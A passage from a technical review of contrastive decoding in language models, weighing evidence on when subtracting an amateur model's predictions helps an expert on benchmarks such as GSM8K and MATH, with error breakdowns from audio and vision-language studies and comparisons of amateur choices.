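The totals also don't show how many answers changed in each direction. A fall from 530 to 515 solved problems could mean that contrast spoiled 15 correct answers and corrected none, or that it spoiled 150 and corrected 135. In the second case, contrast would be correcting many mistakes on hard problems but spoiling even more correct answers.

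### Equal accuracy, unequal gains

The 7-billion-parameter expert on GSM8K and the 65-billion-parameter expert on MATH started from almost the same accuracy, 10.7% and 10.6%. Contrast raised the first score by 3.6 points but did not raise the second. The difference between the two changes, 3.9 points, is about 2.7 standard errors. A separate table on contrast strength in the same paper lists 13.6% rather than 14.3% for the smaller expert, with what appear to be identical settings. With that figure, the difference would be 3.2 points, or 2.3 standard errors.

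If "beyond the expert's ability" means that the expert rarely succeeds, this comparison counts against the conjecture. The small expert solved grade-school problems as rarely as the large expert solved competition problems, but contrastive decoding still helped the small expert.

The gap in accuracy between expert and amateur was probably similar in the two cases, which weakens the defence that the conjecture depends on that gap and not on difficulty itself. O'Brien and Lewis do not give the amateur's score on either benchmark, so the gaps have to be estimated. On MATH, the amateur presumably scored below 3.0%, the score of a LLaMA model nearly five times its size. That would put the largest expert at least 7.6 points ahead. On GSM8K, Wei and colleagues tested models of about the amateur's size from two other families, using chains of thought. A GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters scored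 0.5%, and a LaMDA model with 2 billion scored 1.9%. If the LLaMA amateur was similar, the small expert was 9 or 10 points ahead of it.

Two gaps of about the same size therefore produced quite different results, though the gaps could still have differed token by token. The 530 problems the large expert solved may be easy ones that it solves with comfortable margins, and it may be unable to make any progress on the remaining 4,470. If so, contrastive decoding would have nothing to correct in either group.

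Touvron and colleagues' results suggest that the division is not that sharp. They had the same 65-billion-parameter model write 256 solutions to each MATH problem and took the most common final answer, which raised accuracy from 10.6% to 20.5%. For a net total of about 500 more problems, the right answer was the model's most common one, even though a single attempt missed it. These problems were within the model's ability in a fairly plain sense. Contrastive decoding could in principle have recovered many of them, but it produced no net gain.

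For the other four-fifths of the benchmark, the right answer was not the most common one even among 256 attempts. Many of those problems may be "well beyond the expert's ability", but MATH as a whole is not, and a single accuracy for the whole benchmark mixes the two groups.

O'Brien and Lewis did not combine contrast with voting on MATH because the dataset is large and the solutions are long. On GSM8K they did, with 20 samples per problem, and contrast raised the largest expert's score from 68.0% to 74.0%, as large a gain as it gave to single answers. On SVAMP, contrast lowered the single-answer score by 1.3 points but raised the voting score by 1.7. Voting on MATH might therefore have shown a benefit that did not appear with one greedy solution per problem.

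### GSM8K without chains of thought

O'Brien and Lewis's test without chains of thought comes closer to isolating the effect of difficulty, because it kept the expert and the problems the same. When the 65-billion-parameter model had to answer GSM8K questions without first writing out its reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 51% to 13.5%, and contrastive decoding no longer consistently improved the results.

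The result fits the conjecture, but the shorter output that the new prompt called for could also explain it. Small improvements from contrast add up over the steps of a written solution, but a bare answer is often only a token or two long. Contrast might therefore fail in this setting even if the expert were much better than the amateur. This explanation does not apply to MATH, where the models did write out their steps, so the two failures may have different causes.

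They could share one if written steps are of little use to a model on problems as hard as MATH. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse on MATH when they generated their own solution first than when they gave the answer immediately. But those models were weaker than LLaMA-65B, and O'Brien and Lewis did not run MATH without chains of thought, so the parallel is only a possibility.

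Low starting accuracy alone evidently doesn't determine whether contrastive decoding will help. The small expert improved on GSM8K with chains of thought, where it started at 10.7%. The large expert started at 10.6% on MATH and at 13.5% on GSM8K without chains of thought, and it did not improve in either case.

### Failures on easier tasks

Contrast also failed to help on tasks well within the experts' ability. The largest expert solved 69.1% of SVAMP problems without contrast and 67.8% with it. That loss is only about 0.6 standard errors, assuming the usual 1,000 test problems, but the largest expert clearly did not gain from contrast as the three smaller experts did.

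The results on commonsense questions are more consistent. CommonsenseQA asks multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where one is likely to find a hamburger. Contrast lowered the score of every expert:

- from 40.0% to 37.3% at 7 billion parameters
- from 60.4% to 58.5% at 13 billion
- from 66.4% to 62.8% at 30 billion
- from 77.5% to 77.1% at 65 billion

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some unstated intermediate reasoning, contrastive decoding raised the scores of two experts and lowered those of two others. It also lowered scores on two tests of factual recall by about two points. Without contrastive decoding, the largest expert answered 60.0% of one test and 72.2% of the other correctly.

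So when contrastive decoding fails on a benchmark, that doesn't by itself show that the benchmark is too hard. Under the amplification argument, it can also fail on easy tasks because the amateur can do them too, which again leaves no gap between the models. That probably doesn't explain the result on CommonsenseQA. In Wei and colleagues' tests, models with 1.3 and 2 billion parameters scored just under 20% on it, about what guessing among five options gives. If the LLaMA amateur was anywhere near that level, the 30-billion-parameter expert was more than 40 points ahead of it, and contrastive decoding still lowered the expert's score by 3.6 points.

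### What else could explain the MATH result?

The experiment cannot show whether the conjecture or one of its rivals is right, because O'Brien and Lewis did not take the measurements that would distinguish them. They did not vary the contrast strength on MATH, and they do not report the amateur's MATH score, either model's token probabilities, or results by difficulty level. Results by level would have tested the conjecture with little extra work, since it predicts gains at level 1 that shrink towards level 5.

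The settings are the easiest alternative to blame. O'Brien and Lewis chose a contrast strength of 0.5 because it worked well on tasks such as GSM8K, and they note that the best value depends on the task. The next table gives the number of points by which each strength changed the experts' GSM8K scores. (It draws on their separate results for contrast strength, so some gains at 0.5 differ slightly from those above.)

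| Contrast strength | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.8 | +4.0 | +4.8 | +6.7 |
| 0.5 | +2.9 | +5.9 | +8.2 | +5.8 |
| 1 | +0.3 | +3.4 | +6.8 | −6.4 |

The largest expert's score moved by 13 points between the best and the worst setting. It was the only expert that did better at 0.25 than at 0.5, and the only one that did worse with full-strength contrast than with none. If long MATH solutions need a gentler contrast than GSM8K solutions, a strength of 0.5 could have turned a gain into a small loss. The 30-billion-parameter expert, which did gain on MATH, had the GSM8K score that held up best at a strength of 1. This would make sense if 0.5 was too strong for MATH, but with only four models the pattern may well be an accident. The two smallest experts don't quite fit it, since their GSM8K scores also held up at a strength of 1 but they gained nothing on MATH.

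Calculation slips may also explain the MATH result. In O'Brien and Lewis's small count of errors on GSM8K, contrastive decoding led to more of these slips while improving other parts of the reasoning. A MATH solution can take many lines of algebra, and one wrong sign can make the answer wrong, so contrast could improve the plan of a solution but lose the benefit to calculation errors. If so, the expert does have something the amateur lacks, and the conjecture is right about the mechanism but wrong about why contrast didn't help on MATH. But nobody has counted errors on MATH with and without contrast, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

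The notation of MATH may also affect the results. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the problems and solutions in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses many backslashes and braces, and they score a final answer by matching it against the reference. Their scorer ignores some differences, such as spacing, units, and 0.5 for 1/2, but a missing brace can cause it to mark a correct solution wrong. Contrastive decoding can lower the score of an easy token such as a closing brace when the amateur assigns it a higher probability than the expert does.

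The plausibility mask limits this kind of damage. When the expert gives a token more than 10/11 of the probability, or about 91%, every other token falls below the cutoff and contrast cannot change the choice. Most braces are probably that predictable to a 65-billion-parameter model. Contrast also did not harm answer formatting on GSM8K, where 95.6% of solutions sampled with contrast contained a readable final answer, compared with 95.2% without it. But GSM8K answers are plain numbers, and O'Brien and Lewis give no such figure for MATH.

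Of these rival explanations, the untuned strength seems the most serious, since there is direct evidence that it can change a score by more than any effect at issue on MATH. All of them share a weakness with the conjecture: they still have to explain why the 30-billion-parameter expert gained while the next smaller and next larger experts did not.

### Later runs with two models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the two-model method on MATH with newer models. Outsiders could not have repeated the original experiment exactly, because the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur model were not public.

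The most similar later runs used GSM8K. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (Phan, Tran and Phan, 2024) included ordinary contrastive decoding as a baseline, with the same alpha and contrast strength as in 2023. This baseline raised the score of Llama 2 7B from 14.3% to 15.4% and that of Llama 2 13B from 29.4% to 32.8%. The test has 1,319 problems, so if the runs are treated as independent, the smaller gain is under one standard error and the larger is just under two. Both gains are smaller than those of the first-generation LLaMA models of the same sizes. Phan and colleagues say they did not explore more complex reasoning tasks.

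*Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports Llama 2 7B scores of 14.32% without contrast, 15.39% with ordinary contrast and 17.28% with Phan and colleagues' own variant. These match the 2024 figures to the second decimal place, so they are unlikely to come from a separate run that would confirm the earlier result. In a new result from the same paper, contrast with a smaller amateur raised the score of a Llama 2 7B expert with additional training for the task from 27.06% to 28.43%.

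*Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (2024) also has a two-model baseline, with newer experts such as Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Its English tests are GSM8K, a GSM8K variant called GSM-Plus, and AQuA, but again not MATH.

Other work changes the method too much to count as a replication. *LightReasoner* (2025) compares an expert with an amateur from the Qwen2.5 family, but uses the differences to train the expert rather than to decode from it. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies contrast while decoding on competition problems, but has no separate amateur. The subtracted scores come from the expert itself when given a copy of its own working with the most confident tokens blanked out.

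### MATH since 2023

The scores in O'Brien and Lewis's table are now outdated. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the trend of accuracy with model size and estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH. They called this impractical and expected progress to require new algorithms. Training on mathematical text turned out to help a great deal. In Touvron and colleagues' comparison, Google's PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 1.5%, while Minerva, the same model after further training on mathematics, scored 14.1%, which was higher than the score of a LLaMA model eight times its size.

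Small models have since scored much higher. Most recent scores are for MATH500, a 500-problem sample, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2023 figures. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) reports 26.6% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than the 2023 amateur but scores more than twice as high as the 2023 expert. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 84.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026), QwQ-32B, a reasoning model half the size of LLaMA-65B, scores 97.1% with ordinary decoding, writing over 4,000 tokens per problem on average. With an expert that accurate, contrastive decoding could correct only about 15 of the 500 answers.

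Some of this progress may come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 10.4% of MATH500 problems correctly when given only the first 40% of each question. LLaMA-65B scored about the same in 2023 with the full questions.

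## Which kinds of error does contrast correct?

A misread question and a multiplication error count as the same failure in a benchmark score. If contrast corrects some kinds of mistake more easily than others, a model's gain depends partly on which mistakes it makes. Two experts with the same accuracy could then respond quite differently to contrast, as the small expert on GSM8K and the large one on MATH did.

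### A hand count of 100 problems

O'Brien and Lewis picked 100 GSM8K problems at random, read the solutions written with and without contrast, and labeled each wrong answer with one main cause.

| Main cause of the wrong answer | Without contrast | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
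| All wrong answers | 54 | 52 |

They concluded that contrast makes a model worse at arithmetic but better at logical reasoning. The error counts are too small to support either conclusion. If contrast had no effect on arithmetic, and each of the 12 arithmetic errors was equally likely to occur with or without it, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would still happen 39% of the time. If contrast kept the original four errors and added four new ones, the probability of a split that uneven is 12.5%. The drops of two and three errors in the other main categories are even smaller relative to chance variation. The sample also shows a gain of only two problems in 100, compared with 5.8 points on the full test, so much of the effect it was meant to explain seems to be missing from it.

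Recording only one cause per wrong answer can also distort the error counts. A solution that misreads the question can't fail on arithmetic alone. If contrast corrects the misreading, some of these solutions will then fail because of a multiplication error, so the count of arithmetic errors will rise even though the model calculates as well as before.

### Copying, arithmetic and recall

To test arithmetic separately, O'Brien and Lewis had the models complete bare multiplications and subtractions with numbers of up to four digits. Accuracy fell slightly for every expert: from 31.0% to 30.9%, from 36.3% to 35.6%, from 52.3% to 52.2%, and for the largest from 58.4% to 57.6%. The paper prints the number of equations as "1,0000". Even if that means 10,000, the largest loss is a little over one standard error.

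These losses are hard to reconcile with a doubling of arithmetic errors. The largest expert's error rate on bare equations rose from 41.6% to 42.4%, a relative increase of about 2%. Either the doubling in the hand count was mostly chance or, though nobody has checked this, contrast does more harm to a calculation inside a paragraph of working than to one standing alone.

The evidence on copying comes from far more data. O'Brien and Lewis compared about 26,000 solutions sampled with contrast to the corresponding solutions sampled without it. Contrast raised accuracy from 44.6% to 51.1% and reduced the overlap between the solution and the wording of the question. The solutions were about equally long, 217 characters against 215, so the gain didn't come from writing more steps. A small model that can't solve a problem probably restates it instead, in which case subtraction penalises the tokens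 that restate it. Contrast would then be reducing copying in the same way that it reduced repetition in stories. But the comparison doesn't establish that less copying caused the better answers. O'Brien and Lewis also used a set of automatic scores to measure the quality of reasoning in greedy solutions, and found no significant differences.

Contrast lowered the largest expert's scores on two factual-recall tests. Its score fell from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, which is multiple-choice, and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. (The paper prints the losses as 2.4 and 2.1 points, which don't match its own scores.) TriviaQA's answer key is incomplete. O'Brien and Lewis read 100 answers marked wrong from each method and found that about half were right. After correcting for this, contrast still lowers the TriviaQA score, from roughly 85.8% to 83.7%.

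The "obvious blindness" that Chang and colleagues described would produce losses like these, since a small model also knows many trivia answers. To fix it, they retrained the amateur so that the subtraction would follow the trend in probability across models of several sizes. The gains over ordinary contrast were largest where ordinary contrast made more mistakes on easier tasks. On CommonsenseQA, where ordinary contrast lowered the score of every LLaMA expert, their version let a 6.9-billion-parameter model predict the text better than a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. Nobody has run their version on the LLaMA models, so it offers only indirect evidence about those models' TriviaQA loss.

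### Four kinds of error in audio models

The most detailed breakdown of errors comes from Lin and colleagues, who tested three models that answer questions about sound recordings (Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3). The questions were multiple-choice and covered such things as a speaker's emotion or which animal is making a noise. The amateur was always a weakened version of the expert. In the two most effective methods, it received either no recording or one distorted with random noise. They used a contrast strength of 1 and greedy decoding as the baseline.

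They sorted wrong answers into four classes:

- False "no audio": the model says that it received no recording, or asks for one.
- Reasoned error: it gives specific evidence for a wrong answer, for instance that the sound of water flowing around rocks must mean a river.
- Bare assertion: it states a wrong answer with no evidence.
- Guess or refusal: it says that it is unsure, or declines to answer.

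GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the responses. Six people independently labelled 300 of them to check its labels. For Qwen2.5-Omni, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.707 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with one another was almost the same, at 0.712. For the other two models, people and GPT-4o chose the same label 85.0% and 93.5% of the time.

The correction rate of a class is the percentage of its errors that contrast turned into right answers. Lin and colleagues averaged this rate over the two best methods. The second column of the next table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-Omni. The remaining columns cover only the first token of each answer under the method with no recording.

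| Kind of error | Correction rate | Amateur's probability for the expert's first token | First token changed | Corrected if it changed | Corrected if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "no audio" | 41.2% | 0.66 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Guess or refusal | 34.2% | 0.61 | 86.5% | 43.3% | 22.5% |
| Reasoned error | 22.8% | 0.40 | 82.0% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Bare assertion | 19.1% | 0.16 | 56.2% | 24.6% | 14.1% |

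When the amateur had no recording, its ten most likely opening tokens included "Hmm" in over 80% of cases and "Sorry" in over 20%. The expert tends to open the same way when it goes on to guess or to deny hearing anything. Subtraction removes that opening, and an answer that starts differently has a fair chance of ending differently. The amateur rarely favours the opening of a bare wrong assertion such as "The answer is C", so subtraction has less effect there. When a wrong answer gives its reasoning after a neutral opening, changing the opening seldom changes the reasoning.

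The three models made very different mistakes. About two-thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors were guesses or false claims that there was no audio. Reasoned errors made up 80.5% of DeSTA2.5-Audio's mistakes, and contrast corrected 18.3% of them. Bare assertions made up 99.5% of Audio Flamingo 3's mistakes, and contrast corrected 17.6% of them. Both rates are close to those for the same classes in Qwen2.5-Omni.

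Rates that low leave little or no net gain, because contrast also turns some right answers into wrong ones. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% on MMAU, a test of 1,000 questions about speech, sound and music. Contrast corrected 17.6% of its errors, which would add 4.4 points, but turned 6.2% of its right answers wrong, which would subtract 4.7. Both rates are averages over all tasks, so these estimates are rough. Its actual score fell by 1.1 points with one method and 2.2 with the other. On the same test, Qwen2.5-Omni gained 3.8 and 2.6 points.

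### What carries over to mathematics

The errors that contrast corrected best, those from overlooking the recording, have no direct counterpart in mathematics, because a text model solving an algebra problem has no recording. The multiple-choice format also inflates the correction rates. If a question has four options and contrast replaces a wrong answer with another option at random, the new answer is right a third of the time. A correction rate of 20% could therefore come from changing 60% of the wrong answers at random. Random changes would almost never correct the answer to an open-ended arithmetic problem.

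The amateurs are also weak in different ways. Lin and colleagues' amateur is the same network as the expert and has the same skill at argument. Once a faulty argument is under way, both versions have the same text to continue and may well continue it in the same way, so the difference between them can't reveal the fault. O'Brien and Lewis's far smaller amateur was presumably a much worse reasoner than the expert, so subtracting its scores could plausibly penalise poor reasoning, as their small count suggests. Li and Wang (2026), in *DeCoVec*, also report fewer logical flaws on mathematics problems, along with less repetitive output. Their amateur was the same model as the expert but without the worked examples in its prompt, so it lacked guidance on how to approach the task.

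In each case, contrast seems to correct mistakes that the amateur makes more readily than the expert. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, observed this in text-only questions about a passage. Models sometimes ignore the passage and answer from memory. One remedy uses the model without the passage as the amateur, so that subtraction penalises the remembered answer.

This raised the average score of six models from 60.3 to 68.1 on passages that contradict what the models had learned. On ordinary passages, where memory and passage agree, it lowered the score from 74.7 to 72.6. The loss came from answers that the passage supported, and it was greater where the model gave the same answer a higher probability without the passage. When Lee and colleagues applied contrast only to answers that did not appear in the passage, the ordinary score rose to 76.0, above the original 74.7,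 and the score on contradictory passages stayed at about 68.

### Gains with other causes

Some apparent corrections may be unrelated to the errors that contrast is supposed to correct. The main dispute concerns vision-language models, which often describe objects that are not in the picture. One popular remedy, visual contrastive decoding, uses the same model with a noisy image as the amateur. The noise is meant to make the amateur predict objects that are not there, so that subtracting its predictions removes those objects from the description.

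Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that most of the evidence that contrast reduces object hallucination is an artefact. The usual test, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and half of the correct answers are "Yes". They found that a model given a noisy image mostly answers "No", so subtracting its scores pushes the expert towards "Yes" whatever the image shows. On one part of the test, where LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes" too rarely, contrast raised its share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "Yes" too often, contrast raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

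They then tried two sham methods without an amateur model. Adding an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible raised accuracy on the first part to 87.6%. Switching close calls to "Yes" raised it to 89.6%, higher than contrast had.

Yin and colleagues also argue that the plausibility mask accounts for nearly all of the gain under sampling. Many reported gains are measured against random sampling, and the mask alone makes sampling nearly greedy. In one example the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling gets the answer wrong about one time in eleven. With alpha at 0.1 the cutoff is 9.12%, so the mask removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly. But "nearly all" overstates their own results. Over the nine combinations of model and question set in their main comparison, the mask alone added 1.4 points on average and full visual contrastive decoding added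 2.0, with contrast ahead in all nine. Part of the difference may come from the push towards "Yes", but they don't measure that effect separately.

A later paper, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measures which answers contrast moves. A method that corrects false "Yes" answers should push against them and leave true ones alone. Visual contrastive decoding pushed both kinds further towards "Yes", by 3.32 in log-odds for the false answers and 3.60 for the true ones. In random pairs of one false and one true "Yes", it favoured the false one less 52.3% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Two related methods did so 63.9% and 69.1% of the time.

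One possible explanation is that the amateur's internal activity still indicated fairly well whether the object was present, and information present in both versions largely cancels in the subtraction. Adding one fixed number to the "Yes" score on all 9,000 questions gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.49%) or any of the three contrastive methods. The fixed number was the best of a range tried on the same questions, which favours it somewhat, but it contains no information about any picture. For written captions, replacing the contrast with random noise also worked at least as well.

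Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept that these side effects distort the usual tests, but they dispute the conclusion that contrast never works. They built 2,000 questions with five objects to choose from and measured, before any masking, whether subtraction favoured the objects in the picture over the absent ones. Their measure is the expert's margin minus the amateur's. They also counted the errors that each method corrected and introduced. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose accuracy without contrast was 71.1%, four methods gave these results:

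| Method | How it weakens the amateur | Questions where contrast favoured the real objects | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | noisy image | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% |
| ICD | misleading instruction | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% |
| SID | only the least important parts of the image | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% |
| AvisC | image representations altered using attention | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% |

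The criticism holds for VCD's noisy image, which favoured the wrong objects more often than the right ones, but the other three amateurs helped. Tripling the contrast strength raised accuracy for ICD and AvisC, which nearly always favoured the right objects, and lowered it for SID and VCD.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, ICD succeeded here, but with InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B it favoured the real objects on only 5.6% of questions and cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. Second, Chen and colleagues scored sampled answers. At a strength of 1, an amateur that scored every option equally would simply double the expert's margins, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so some of the gain could come from moving towards greedy decoding.

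Little of this criticism applies to the GSM8K results. The answers there are numbers, so contrast could not have helped by favouring "Yes", and O'Brien and Lewis compared contrast with greedy decoding, where the mask alone changes nothing. When they sampled instead, the mask alone improved single answers but not the answers chosen by a vote over many samples, which full contrast did improve. Their results on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions are more open to the criticism. For example, the 30-billion-parameter expert gained six points on AQuA, but they did not check whether contrast had merely shifted it towards certain option letters.

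### Error type or difficulty?

Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5-Audio had similar scores without contrast (45.1% and 48.1%) on MMAR, one of Lin and colleagues' tests, which requires reasoning about mixed recordings such as speech over music. Contrast with an amateur that received no recording raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 9.2 points and lowered DeSTA2.5-Audio's by 1.9. When the amateur received a distorted recording instead, the scores rose by 8.0 and 0.9 points. The makeup of the models' errors can explain this difference, but their starting accuracy can't. Qwen2.5-Omni gained most on emotion identification, its worst task, where its score rose from 22.6% to 52.0%. Guesses and false claims that there was no audio made up 80.7% of its errors on that task.

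The type of error may therefore predict the gain from contrast better than difficulty does, but the evidence is thin because it comes from three models that also differ in design and training. Difficulty still matters within a single type of error. Contrast corrected 70.7% of Qwen2.5-Omni's false "no audio" errors when the question was about the speaker's gender, but only 32.5% when it was about the speaker's emotion. Even when the model no longer outputs "no audio", it still has to classify the speech correctly, and emotion is harder to classify than gender.

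The same could be true of mathematics. If the 7-billion-parameter expert failed on GSM8K mainly by restating questions and skipping steps, while the 65-billion-parameter expert failed on MATH by confidently choosing the wrong method, contrast would have had more to correct in the smaller model even though the two scored equally. Sorting a few hundred failed solutions from each model by type of error would test this.

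## How does the gain depend on the gap between the two models?

If contrast amplifies what the expert has learned better than the amateur, replacing the amateur should change the gain. Several groups have tried this and found that a wider gap often helps, provided the amateur still makes the same kinds of mistakes as the expert. However, neither the difference in size nor the difference in accuracy predicts the gain well.

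### Replacing the amateur

Li and colleagues tried every pairing of expert and amateur within the GPT-2 family. The text improved as the size difference grew, and the largest expert with the smallest amateur did best. When the same model served as both expert and amateur, the text was highly repetitive. The text was also poor when the amateur was larger than the expert.

The trend did not continue below the smallest GPT-2 model. Li and colleagues tried a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous two. MAUVE fell to 0.73, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in their main tests of GPT-2 XL. A trigram model is far weaker than any GPT-2 model, but its mistakes have little in common with the expert's, so penalising them doesn't remove the expert's faults. Neural models share faults even when their sizes differ greatly. When the decoder always took the most probable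 text, GPT-2 XL repeated 71% of its four-token sequences, and GPT-3 Davinci, which is over a hundred times larger, still repeated 40%.

An amateur can also be too weak to help. If it gives every token the same probability, the gap in skill is as wide as possible, but contrast only scales up the expert's margins between tokens, so greedy decoding produces the same text as it would with the expert alone.

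O'Brien and Lewis tested four amateurs on GSM8K: a fully trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, two earlier checkpoints of that model, and the 65-billion-parameter expert with wrong worked examples in its prompt. They also tested an expert and amateur from the FLAN-T5 family. The table shows one of the two checkpoints. The gaps marked "about" assume that the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur solves 1% or 2% of the problems, as similar models do.

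| Expert | Amateur | Ratio of sizes | Gap in GSM8K accuracy (points) | Change with contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-type 1.5B | 5 | about 9 | +3.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | LLaMA-type 1.5B | 43 | about 50 | +5.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 7B, after 130 billion training tokens | 9 | not reported | +6.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 7B, finished (1.3 trillion tokens) | 9 | 40 | −1.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | itself, with wrong examples | 1 | 10 | +1.0 |
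| FLAN-T5 11B | FLAN-T5 80M | 138 | not reported | +0.7 |

With the finished 7B amateur, the expert's score fell from 51.0% to 49.9%. O'Brien and Lewis conclude that this amateur harms the expert, but the drop is less than one standard error, so harm is not established. There is much stronger evidence that the finished amateur fails to give the benefit that partly trained copies of it give. The expert scored 57.0% with the copy from a tenth of the way through training and 56.8% with the other copy, from 23% of the way through. The first of these scores is about 7 points higher than the score with the finished amateur, a difference of more than three standard errors.

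The fully trained amateur was still 40 points behind the expert. That is about four times the gap between the 7B expert and its 1.5B amateur, a pair that did benefit from contrastive decoding. The ratio of model sizes does not predict the gain any better. The FLAN-T5 pair had by far the largest ratio and gained less than a standard error, though FLAN-T5 had already trained on GSM8K, which may have left less for contrastive decoding to improve.

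One plausible explanation is that the fully trained 7B amateur assigned very high probability to many easy, correct tokens, so subtraction penalised them. The early copies would share the expert's faults but assign less probability to correct tokens. O'Brien and Lewis suggest a related explanation, that contrast against an early copy emphasises behaviour that models learn late in training. They did not compare the amateurs' token probabilities, which would show whether either explanation is correct.

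### Training on the contrast

*LightReasoner* has the most systematic comparison of amateurs, although it uses contrast to train the expert rather than to decode from it. The expert writes the first 128 tokens of a solution to a GSM8K training problem. At each token the researchers compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, the average of log (expert probability / amateur probability) weighted by the expert's probabilities. They keep only the tokens where the divergence exceeds 0.4, about a fifth of them.

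Each of these positions gets a training target, in which the candidates that survive a plausibility mask (alpha = 0.2) have probabilities proportional to the ratio of expert to amateur probability. The expert trains towards these targets and then runs without the amateur.

The researchers kept two experts from the Qwen2.5-Math family fixed and varied the amateur. In the next table, the gap is the expert's GSM8K accuracy minus the amateur's, and the average covers five tests, including GSM8K and MATH.

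| Expert | Amateur | Gap (points) | GSM8K, before → after | MATH, before → after | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | general 0.5B | 38.2 | 42.5 → 70.6 | 34.2 → 59.3 | +15.4 |
| Math-1.5B | general 1.5B | 35.1 | 42.5 → 63.4 | 34.2 → 57.1 | +11.4 |
| Math-1.5B | Math-1.5B-Instruct | −42.3 | 42.5 → 41.4 | 34.2 → 35.5 | +0.5 |
| Math-7B | general 0.5B | 53.2 | 57.5 → 67.9 | 51.8 → 57.8 | +6.9 |
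| Math-7B | general 1.5B | 50.1 | 57.5 → 69.0 | 51.8 → 56.0 | +6.3 |
| Math-7B | Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 51.8 → 50.2 | −3.0 |
| Math-7B | Math-1.5B-Instruct | −27.3 | 57.5 → 59.4 | 51.8 → 49.0 | −0.6 |

For each expert, the gains are large when the expert is much better than the amateur and roughly zero when the amateur is the better model. The two models don't need to differ in size, since the general 1.5B model worked well as the amateur for a mathematics model of the same size. This supports the idea that contrastive decoding exploits differences in skill. But the gain does not rise steadily with the gap. The 7B expert did worse with an amateur that scored 15 points below it than with one that scored 27 points above it. Most of the loss was on simple word problems, where its ASDiv score fell from 72.7% to 63.4%.

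The relation reverses across experts, with larger gaps tending to go with smaller gains. In its main results, *LightReasoner* pairs five experts with the same 0.5B amateur, which solves 4.3% of GSM8K. The gaps were 38, 53, 71, 81 and 91 points, and the corresponding average changes over seven tests were +11.8, +4.7, +5.6, +0.1 and −0.5. The last two experts had already been trained extensively in solving problems and had little left to gain on GSM8K, but they had plenty of room to improve on harder tests. The strongest expert fell from 41.5% to 39.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

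The sizes of the gains should also be treated with some caution, because the original and trained models were each tested with the prompt that suited them best. The original Math-1.5B model scored 42.5% with a bare question and 38.4% when told to reason step by step, while the trained model used the step-by-step prompt. In four published examples, the original model gives its answer before explaining it, and the trained model works the problem out first. Some of the 28-point gain on GSM8K may therefore come from learning to write a chain of thought before answering. Comparisons between amateurs are safer, since training against the Instruct model brought no such gain.

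The choice of training problems matters to the amplification argument. The researchers used GSM8K because its problems "largely fall within the Expert model's capability". They note that the divergence between the two models can still be large when both follow a wrong line of reasoning. The filter then keeps the shared error as if it were expertise, and training reinforces it. The researchers used easy problems and stopped after 128 tokens to make this less likely. But they didn't train on problems beyond the expert's ability, so they have shown only that easy problems work, and it is still a reasonable guess that hard ones would be harmful.

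Results on harder tests are mixed. Training against the 0.5B amateur raised the Math-7B expert's score on OlympiadBench only from 16.0% to 16.9%, and lowered its score on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems, from 14.0% to 12.1%. These results fit the conjecture, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 19.1% to 36.5% on OlympiadBench. Small changes to the method also affect these scores considerably. The Math-1.5B expert scored 11.4% on Minerva Math with 128 tokens per solution and 18.8% with 64.

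### When a stronger amateur works better

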